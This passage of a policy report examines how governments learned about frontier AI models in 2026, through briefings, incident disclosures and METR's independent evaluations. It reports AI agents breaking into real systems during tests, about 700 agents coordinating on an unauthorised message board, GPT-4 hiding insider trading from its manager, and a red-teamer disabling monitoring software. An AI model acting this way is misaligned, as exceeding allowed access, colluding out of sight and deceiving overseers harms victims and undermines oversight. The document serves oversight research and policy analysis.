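- computing power for government testing and research

One person familiar with the June dispute told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer defy the White House. An administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Such a requirement is hard to reconcile with the clause against licensing in the executive order Trump had signed less than two weeks earlier.

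It is less clear that the threat gave officials much information they would not otherwise have had. Both companies had been giving models to CAISI since 2024. Anthropic says its promises combine existing work with new proposals, and that it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the executive order. The promises are voluntary, so Anthropic can interpret "materially advance" as it likes. The threat most clearly affected when and to whom the companies released their models.

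The contrary argument is that unpredictable penalties teach developers to disclose less. Suppose a company finds a flaw in its model. If it tells officials, they impose a restriction with probability *p*. If it stays silent, they may learn of the flaw from someone else, and they impose the same restriction with probability *q*. Let *L* be the cost of the restriction and *B* any other benefit of telling, such as help with a repair. Telling has an expected cost of *pL* − *B*, and silence has an expected cost of *qL*. The company does better by telling if

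*B* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If officials are more likely to punish a company that stays silent than one that tells them (*q* > *p*), a larger penalty gives companies more reason to tell. If the reverse is true, it gives them more reason to stay silent. The shadow of hierarchy therefore helps only when companies can see that officials treat candour better than concealment.

The events of June give developers reasons both to disclose and to withhold. Amazon's call to the White House showed that officials can learn of a flaw without the developer's help, which raises *q* and favours disclosure. But Anthropic had told the government about its release, let officials test the safeguards and informed them of the extra Mythos customers, and none of this protected it. The government arguably objected to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model, not to its candour. Even so, another developer could reasonably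 conclude that showing officials more gives them more to object to. A partner that finds a jailbreak might also hesitate to report it in writing if the report could shut down a product it depends on.

Five Democratic senators raised a related objection in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August. They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but argued that even justified action does harm when its standards are opaque and unpredictable. They warned that developers may delay releases or move resources away from advanced work, and that customers may switch to Chinese models that Washington cannot turn off. They noted that the shares of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the order, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Their argument is also more about markets than disclosure.

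Disclosure did not visibly collapse after June. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported three intrusions by its own models. Anthropic's reports are better evidence that companies were still willing to admit serious failures, because Hugging Face could have exposed OpenAI's intrusion anyway. This evidence is one-sided, however, because flaws that companies conceal do not appear in the record.

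The threat made companies obey particular requests, but it helped officials learn about models only modestly at best, because in June they already had the model and the jailbreak report. They had no agreed way to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### Proposals for a more predictable review

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the method is to find. If Anthropic's retests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. A common scale would help officials compare cases, but if companies write it alone, they could set the threshold for government action too high.

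The senators wanted Congress to set the rules in law. In the meantime, they asked the administration how an affected company could see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. Anthropic has similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Both proposals would strengthen the government's formal power while making its use easier for companies to predict.

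The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the executive order's review for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The director must consult other officials, but nobody outside the government can check the standard for errors. If it is badly designed, the director could miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one without discovering the mistake.

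As a remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order gives none.

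Consulting the centres would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, though existing contracts and facilities should limit the delay. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch technical mistakes the NSA missed. But the remedy applies only to the voluntary review, and Commerce could issue another export order like the one in June without consulting them.

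## Confidential briefings: Claude Mythos Preview and the incidents of summer 2026

When the Commerce Department issued its export order in June 2026, American officials had already been hearing about Anthropic's cyber models for more than two months, much of it in confidential briefings. A briefing is the easiest tool for an agency to use, because it needs no testers or secure computers and a company can arrange one in days. But the company chooses what to include, and officials can rarely check what they are told.

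### Who heard about Mythos Preview

News of the model first got out about two weeks before the 7 April announcement, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic warned that the model posed serious new cybersecurity risks, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. About a week later, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company about the security of AI models (Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026)). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that Vance had become increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

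Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it briefed senior American officials, including staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and government networks from attack. Other governments and regulators heard about the model later, and some may have heard only from each other.

| Audience | Known contact in 2026 | Access to a Mythos model |
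|---|---|---|
| White House | Briefing by early April, and a meeting with Dario Amodei on 17 April | Negotiating for civilian agencies in April |
| CAISI | Briefing before 7 April | Reportedly testing by 21 April |
| CISA | Briefing before 7 April | None in April, but using the model by early July |
| British financial authorities | Talks with the NCSC and banks by 12 April | AISI had tested the model |
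| European Commission | Discussions with Anthropic by 17 April | None by 1 July |
| Financial Stability Board | Anthropic due to brief members, as reported on 18 May | None reported |

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (Palyekar and Parashuraman, 2026). In Britain, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority worked through a standing group that also includes eight of the largest banks and two insurers, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. No public source shows that Anthropic briefed that group directly.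 The regulators could get their information from the National Cyber Security Centre, which works closely with the AI Security Institute.

Little is public about what officials heard. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of 7 April, mentions only "ongoing discussions" with American officials about Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities. It also reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned much more than this.

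### Hearing about a model and testing it

Officials who test a model write the questions and see its failures as well as its successes, while officials who are briefed hear only the results the company has picked. AISI had access to Mythos Preview, so it could report independently that the model was a real advance but that its attacks had succeeded only against weakly defended networks. CISA had heard about the model but could not run it. Axios reported on 21 April that the agency still had no access, although more than 40 companies and organisations did.

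The European Commission was in a similar position. Lucilla Sioli, who directs its AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that, "in our analysis of the model", it had significant capabilities, but she confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not given her office access to it (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The analysis must therefore have relied on what Anthropic and others had reported.

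A developer can also gain from frightening officials. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes an administration official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court and needed allies in government. But *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a regular critic of Anthropic, judged this warning to be "more on the real side". AISI's tests also support the warning, though they don't confirm the thousands of flaws, which AISI did not set out to count.

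Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. It could not describe flaws that had not yet been fixed, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one published in April. With a sound hash function, it is practically impossible to find a second document that gives the same string, so a match proves that Anthropic had written the description by then. It doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help.

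In a confidential briefing, a company that won't hand over its records could give the agency a hash of them. The agency could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the records since the briefing, but it would still depend on the company to release them.

### What officials did after the briefings

The Treasury responded fastest. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, but his bank was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and was getting access to the model. Canada's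 finance ministry and central bank met bank executives three days later.

AISI published its first test results on 13 April, almost a week after the Treasury's warning. Acting on Anthropic's word was reasonable here, since a bank that checks its defences because of an exaggerated warning loses fairly little. The case for waiting for test results is stronger when officials are considering taking a product off the market.

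On 15 May the British financial authorities also warned jointly that current models exceeded a skilled human's cyber abilities, at greater speed and lower cost (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026). In August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers that such models could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He asked authorities to support safe release and deployment, and the FSB summary of the letter adds that he wanted financial firms to be able to recover from attacks. The letter shows that Bailey took the threat seriously, but its advice is general enough that he could have given it without a private briefing.

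The briefings also made agencies want the model. The Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both negotiated for access in April. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Bessent's worries about the financial system helped persuade Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to reopen contact with Anthropic, which the president had told agencies to stop using. By early July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government software for bugs, three people told Reuters (*US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code*, carried by Insurance Journal, 2026). Some federal technology leaders, by then waiting on other officials rather than Anthropic, complained privately that Cairncross's office had not adequately briefed them on how to use the model (Defense One, 2026).

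Europe got the least from its talks. In early May Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Within days OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model, which suggests that one developer's refusal can help an agency get access from a rival. Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for more information and for the model (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic maintained that the US government had to clear any transfer to a foreign government. Anthropic did invite ENISA to use Mythos, but on 1 July, after the American export order, the Commission confirmed that ENISA did not yet have access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

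### Reporting their own accidents

Anthropic had reason to make its model sound powerful in the spring, but in the summer it and OpenAI had to describe their own failures and had reason to understate them.

Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published in mid-July, about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The earliest publicly known report to any authority therefore came from the victim. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, updated a week later, describes its contacts with Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other affected services (OpenAI (2026)). It doesn't mention telling a government. OpenAI may have done so privately, but there is no public evidence that it told officials before it told the public.

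At least some members of Congress seem to have got their information from the news. On 31 July the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to Sam Altman to request a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites only OpenAI's public post and press articles.

OpenAI's first account left out several things that an official would want to know:

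- The models had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and into a few more during other tests. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.
- The unreleased model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
- The flawed software was Artifactory, which other organisations also use to manage software packages.

OpenAI added these facts on 28 July. It had written that its security team discovered the activity, but had not said when. The House letter cites a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI did not notice the activity for a week. Some of the delay in disclosure was reasonable, because naming vulnerable software before its maker has a fix helps attackers. That doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the other accounts, but it may not have found them yet, since its review was still going on.

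Anthropic's disclosure was quicker and more detailed. Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, it began searching its records on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, except for one it could not reach, and went public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude broke into real systems. In the most serious incident, the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

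That account doesn't mention notifying a government either. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and most of the transcripts to protect the victims, but promised to release one lightly redacted transcript. Officials who read the post could not repeat the search or check the count of six. The European Commission was not satisfied with either company's documents on the incidents, so it made formal requests in August.

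Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which put most of the blame on a badly configured test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, also covered a fourth case. It concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. The company deserves credit for publishing the less comfortable conclusion, but an official who had only the July account would have focused more on network settings than on the model.

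The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, the same month Anthropic was briefing governments on what its newest model could do to other people's networks. Even a fully candid briefing could not have warned them that one of Anthropic's models had already broken into a real network, because a company can disclose only what it has noticed, and Anthropic had not yet noticed the intrusion.

### The nuclear exchange

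Sometimes the government has to brief the company. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government decides otherwise, so few people at an AI company are cleared to judge a model's answers about such weapons.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. Anthropic supplied Claude, and NNSA specialists tested it in a classified environment for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The specialists could question the model themselves, so they did not have to rely on the company's description of it.

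NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers use it. The engineers built a classifier from the list, tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, and refined it with NNSA's comments. Anthropic could not have designed this safeguard alone, and the government got it into a public product without handing over weapons secrets.

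*Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, a summary Anthropic published in August 2025, reported that a classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The second result is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the test was small. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless prompts has about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a set of 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A clean result on 100 prompts therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3 percent, or nearly 30,000 wrongly flagged conversations per million. In real use, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, and Anthropic added a second system that looked at conversations in context. The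 classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Neither side has published the specialists' findings on Claude's own knowledge of nuclear weapons. That is probably right, since a list of the model's correct answers would help people trying to build such weapons. But it means the public has figures for the safeguard without any measure of how dangerous Claude's knowledge is.

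### What keeps a briefing secret

Anyone can request records from an American or British government agency under freedom-of-information law, but both countries' laws exempt much of what a developer would put in a briefing.

| Rule | What it protects | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Exemption 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information from outside government | No, but the agency must reasonably foresee harm from release |
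| US Exemption 1 | Properly classified information | No, though a court can review the classification |
| UK section 41 | Information given in confidence, where release would be a breach that someone could sue over | Only through the public-interest defence in the law of confidence |
| UK section 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm commercial interests | Yes |
| UK section 23 | Information from or about the security agencies, including GCHQ, to which the NCSC belongs | No |
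| UK section 24 | Other information that must stay secret for national security | Yes |

The American commercial exemption became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Before then, agencies had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer and an agency can meet the second condition by agreeing that a briefing is confidential. In British law, section 41 similarly depends partly on whether the company shared the information in confidence. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't override either law, but it makes an exemption much easier to claim.

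Both laws also cover only recorded information, so if a company talks an official through its findings and nobody takes notes, there is nothing to request. The American law doesn't cover the president's closest advisers or the vice president's office, so it would not apply to Vance's own records of his call with the technology executives. Neither country's law applies to the FSB, an association based in Switzerland, but a member such as the Bank of England could receive a request for its own copies.

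Contracts can also restrict what other companies tell the government. The first partners in Project Glasswing worked under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic loosened in May to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, Anthropic said the partners had asked for the agreements. A bank has good reason to keep its weaknesses private, but Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. His objection seems right at least for regulators, who can keep a bank's secrets and need to know if several banks share a flaw.

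An agency that can't compel answers has a practical reason to accept secrecy, because a company that sees its last briefing in a newspaper will say less at the next one. Some of the material is also dangerous to publish. By 2 June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and publishing the unrepaired ones would have helped attackers.

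Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking what officials heard. The White House and Anthropic still give different accounts of the calls on 12 June that came before the export order. A public record of what officials told Amodei about the threat would help settle whether he refused to fix a known danger or asked a fair question about a vague one.

Legislators have better access to this information than the public, because the exemptions in the American law don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. House committees can also issue subpoenas, so the subcommittee that wrote to Altman was requesting information that its parent committee could have demanded. But members have to know that a briefing took place before they can ask about it. If they hear the same material in a classified session, they can't repeat it to voters or check it with an outside expert.

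Agencies could lessen this drawback without revealing company secrets by publishing the date of each briefing, the model or incident it covered, and which of the company's main claims their own staff had checked. For Mythos Preview, such a list would have shown Congress in April that CISA had heard about the model but had no way to test it.

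## Independent evaluators between company and state: METR and the September 2026 accord

Officials who receive a confidential briefing mostly have to take the company's word. To test the model themselves, they need staff, secure computers and the developer's permission. Alternatively, the developer can show confidential material to an independent evaluator, who tests the model or checks the developer's reasoning. Officials and the public then get the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the confidential material.

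METR, the non-profit that AISI picked to review AISI's own testing accident, has one of the longest public records in this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR did most of them in partnership with the developer, though it tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside evaluators three jobs: confirming that a developer's own tests are sound, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and supplying skills it lacks. All three help the developer, and none is to inform a government, so an official who wants to rely on an evaluator has to look closely at its terms of work.

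### Money, editing and access

Donors fund METR, which takes no payment for its assessments. Developers supply only access to models and the tokens to run them. A company therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can decline to invite METR back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about this dependence. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although an official choosing a supplier would want them.

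METR's control over its own reports has grown. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. When asked about the redactions, Sato replied for METR that they had changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) a draft one week before publication but no right to approve it. They could still redact their own non-public information, and any company could leave the project silently until it had approved what METR could disclose about it.

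The silent exit matters to anyone who treats the results as a picture of the industry. Suppose a share *b* of companies would get a bad result, and a share *d* of those withdraw. The share of good results among the published ones is then

(1 − *b*) / (1 − *bd*).

If three companies in ten would do badly and half of those leave, about 82 percent of the published results will be good, although only 70 percent of the original companies would have done well. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know whether anyone left.

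The depth of access is also negotiable. With black-box access, evaluators see only a model's answers. White-box access extends to the weights, the training data and the developer's documents, and grey-box access lies between the two. Deeper access allows better tests but exposes more of the developer's material. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and described seven security risks, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. They recommend giving evaluators only the access a test needs, for a limited time, and deciding in advance whether the developer or the evaluator is responsible for each safeguard.

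METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, as METR explained in February 2026.

In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter asking for much more than most evaluators get. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, subject to a time-limited redaction process, and could not accept payment that depended on their findings. The signatories wanted evaluators to be free to publish and to speak freely to company boards and "other privileged oversight bodies". They did not ask anyone to send the findings to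 a government.

### What METR saw

The table sets out five pieces of METR's work from October 2025 to November 2026.

| Work | What the company supplied | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, October 2025 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review of it, written answers and staff interviews | It agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026 | The most capable internal models of four developers, with their raw reasoning, and details of how the companies used and monitored them | Internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", but not a highly robust one |
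| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished evidence in addition to the report | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site at OpenAI | Agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before |

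A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. To judge the risk of one, METR asked whether the agents had means, motive and opportunity. It ran its own tests of the agents' abilities and collected incidents in which they had overreached or deceived people. The companies had reported some of these incidents to METR privately.

METR learned most about the safeguards by attacking them. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had covered them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore concludes that a current model would find such an attack very hard, because it has to do its planning in writing. The exercise allowed METR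 to tell officials how someone might get past Anthropic's monitors, which they would not have learned from a briefing.

The Hugging Face investigation gave officials an outsider's account of an event they otherwise knew about from the victim and OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried it out. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate and work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The investigation took six days, a short time for studying an attack that lasted several days, and METR called it brief in the title of its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

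METR has also disagreed with a company that gave it access. In May 2026 it published its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from its models automating research was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and issued a second review to cover the changes. Anthropic gave METR more access that summer, so an unwelcome review does not always end the relationship.

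### What METR had to take on trust

The Frontier Risk Report found that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. This is fairly reassuring, because a company that monitors this reasoning has a good chance of catching a model that plans something harmful. METR tested part of this finding itself by measuring how well models did on four benchmarks when they could not write out their reasoning. But it also relied on what the companies told it about how they had built the models, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

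METR could not confirm those statements by questioning the models. If a company had trained a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, monitors would learn less from reading it than they thought. METR's experiments on misleading reasoning reduce this worry but do not remove it. OpenAI had likewise answered an "assurance checklist" for the GPT-5 evaluation, but some of the wording was redacted, so readers could not see exactly what the company had promised.

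Sometimes METR sees the evidence but cannot pass it on. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, since the assessment was about how to do AI research faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

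The conclusions were also uncertain for reasons unrelated to secrecy. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

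METR could still tell the public that Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was close to twofold, which Anthropic's own report had obscured. That report, published in August, described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

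An official who had only the public version would have thought the company was more certain than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government would want to know this at the time, but METR published it in November.

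### Whether governments used the work

METR lists several links to governments, including a partnership with AISI, technical assistance to the European AI Office, and membership of a NIST consortium and a Californian cybersecurity task force. At least one government unit uses Hawk, the software METR built to run evaluations on a large scale. AISI also uses the kind of measure METR published in March 2025 to estimate how long a task a model can complete.

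Government decisions based on one of METR's reports are much harder to find. METR (2025) described its work as feeding into "government risk tracking", but that is an aim. The European Commission sent its first formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic two days before METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Officials quite likely used the findings privately, since METR helps the AI Office, but no public record shows it.

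Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, had a more direct route to officials. In autumn 2023 it became a partner of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, and that November it presented an experiment at the Bletchley summit. Apollo placed GPT-4 in a simulated trading firm, pressured it to make money, and gave it an inside tip it knew it should not use. The model often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe the set-up in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023).

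Apollo needed no confidential information for its experiment because GPT-4 was already on sale. Apollo could show officials exactly what it had done, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the experiment. But because the trading firm was invented, the experiment showed only that such behaviour was possible and gave little evidence of how often a model would behave this way inside a real company. METR's reports come closer to showing that, but officials cannot repeat the work.

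### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a good deal by talking to employees, and in October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can answer. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had co-written Apollo's trading study. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

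The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the stated problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. In a letter, the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while doing work the company asked for, especially if the rule is unclear about what employees may tell outside evaluators. Outsiders have seen neither the messages nor the investigation, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext.

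Either way, the case could make METR's work harder. Employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may stick to answers that management has approved, and an evaluator has no way of knowing what they left out. The September letter asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations with staff and not to retaliate against evaluators, but it does not ask them to protect the staff. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator.

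### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, ten days before OpenAI announced the dismissals, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company promised to hire an outside auditor. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies promised "robust internal controls" on their models, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, an obvious response to the summer's incidents. Some of the companies were already doing part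 of this or had previously promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time. Trump also considered setting up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

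The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. They agreed to the following dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a plan and timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

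Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract. On the board committee, the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also commits companies only to "aim" for a meeting.

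No published account of the accord or the December dates describes a duty to report to the government. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the task force will learn what the companies choose to tell it. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act is stricter. If the auditor of a listed company finds a serious illegal act and the board fails to deal with it, the company has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it does not, the auditor must. Under a similar clause in the accord, companies could have kept ordinary findings private, but officials would have received those that a board had ignored.

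The accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it defines neither auditors' qualifications nor what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A firm might assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai's own company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. METR's terms don't fill the gap, because METR takes no payment and so cannot be hired in the usual sense.

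### Research centres as assessors

A company that chooses and pays its own examiner has reason to choose a lenient one, and the examiner has reason to want the contract renewed. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 addresses this conflict of interest. The centres can't come to depend on developers' money, because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. Besides the two university centres, the federation suggests one run by MITRE and one by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

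The federation compares its plan with FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines a service and a government agency decides whether to clear it. But cloud companies usually hire and pay their own assessors, so the research centres would be more independent of developers than FedRAMP assessors are of cloud companies.

This design is weak on the government's side because American procurement rules require these centres not only to be free of organisational conflicts of interest, but also to disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them. Unlike METR, a centre sponsored by the Defense Department could not credibly promise a developer that it would keep information from the government if the department wanted it.

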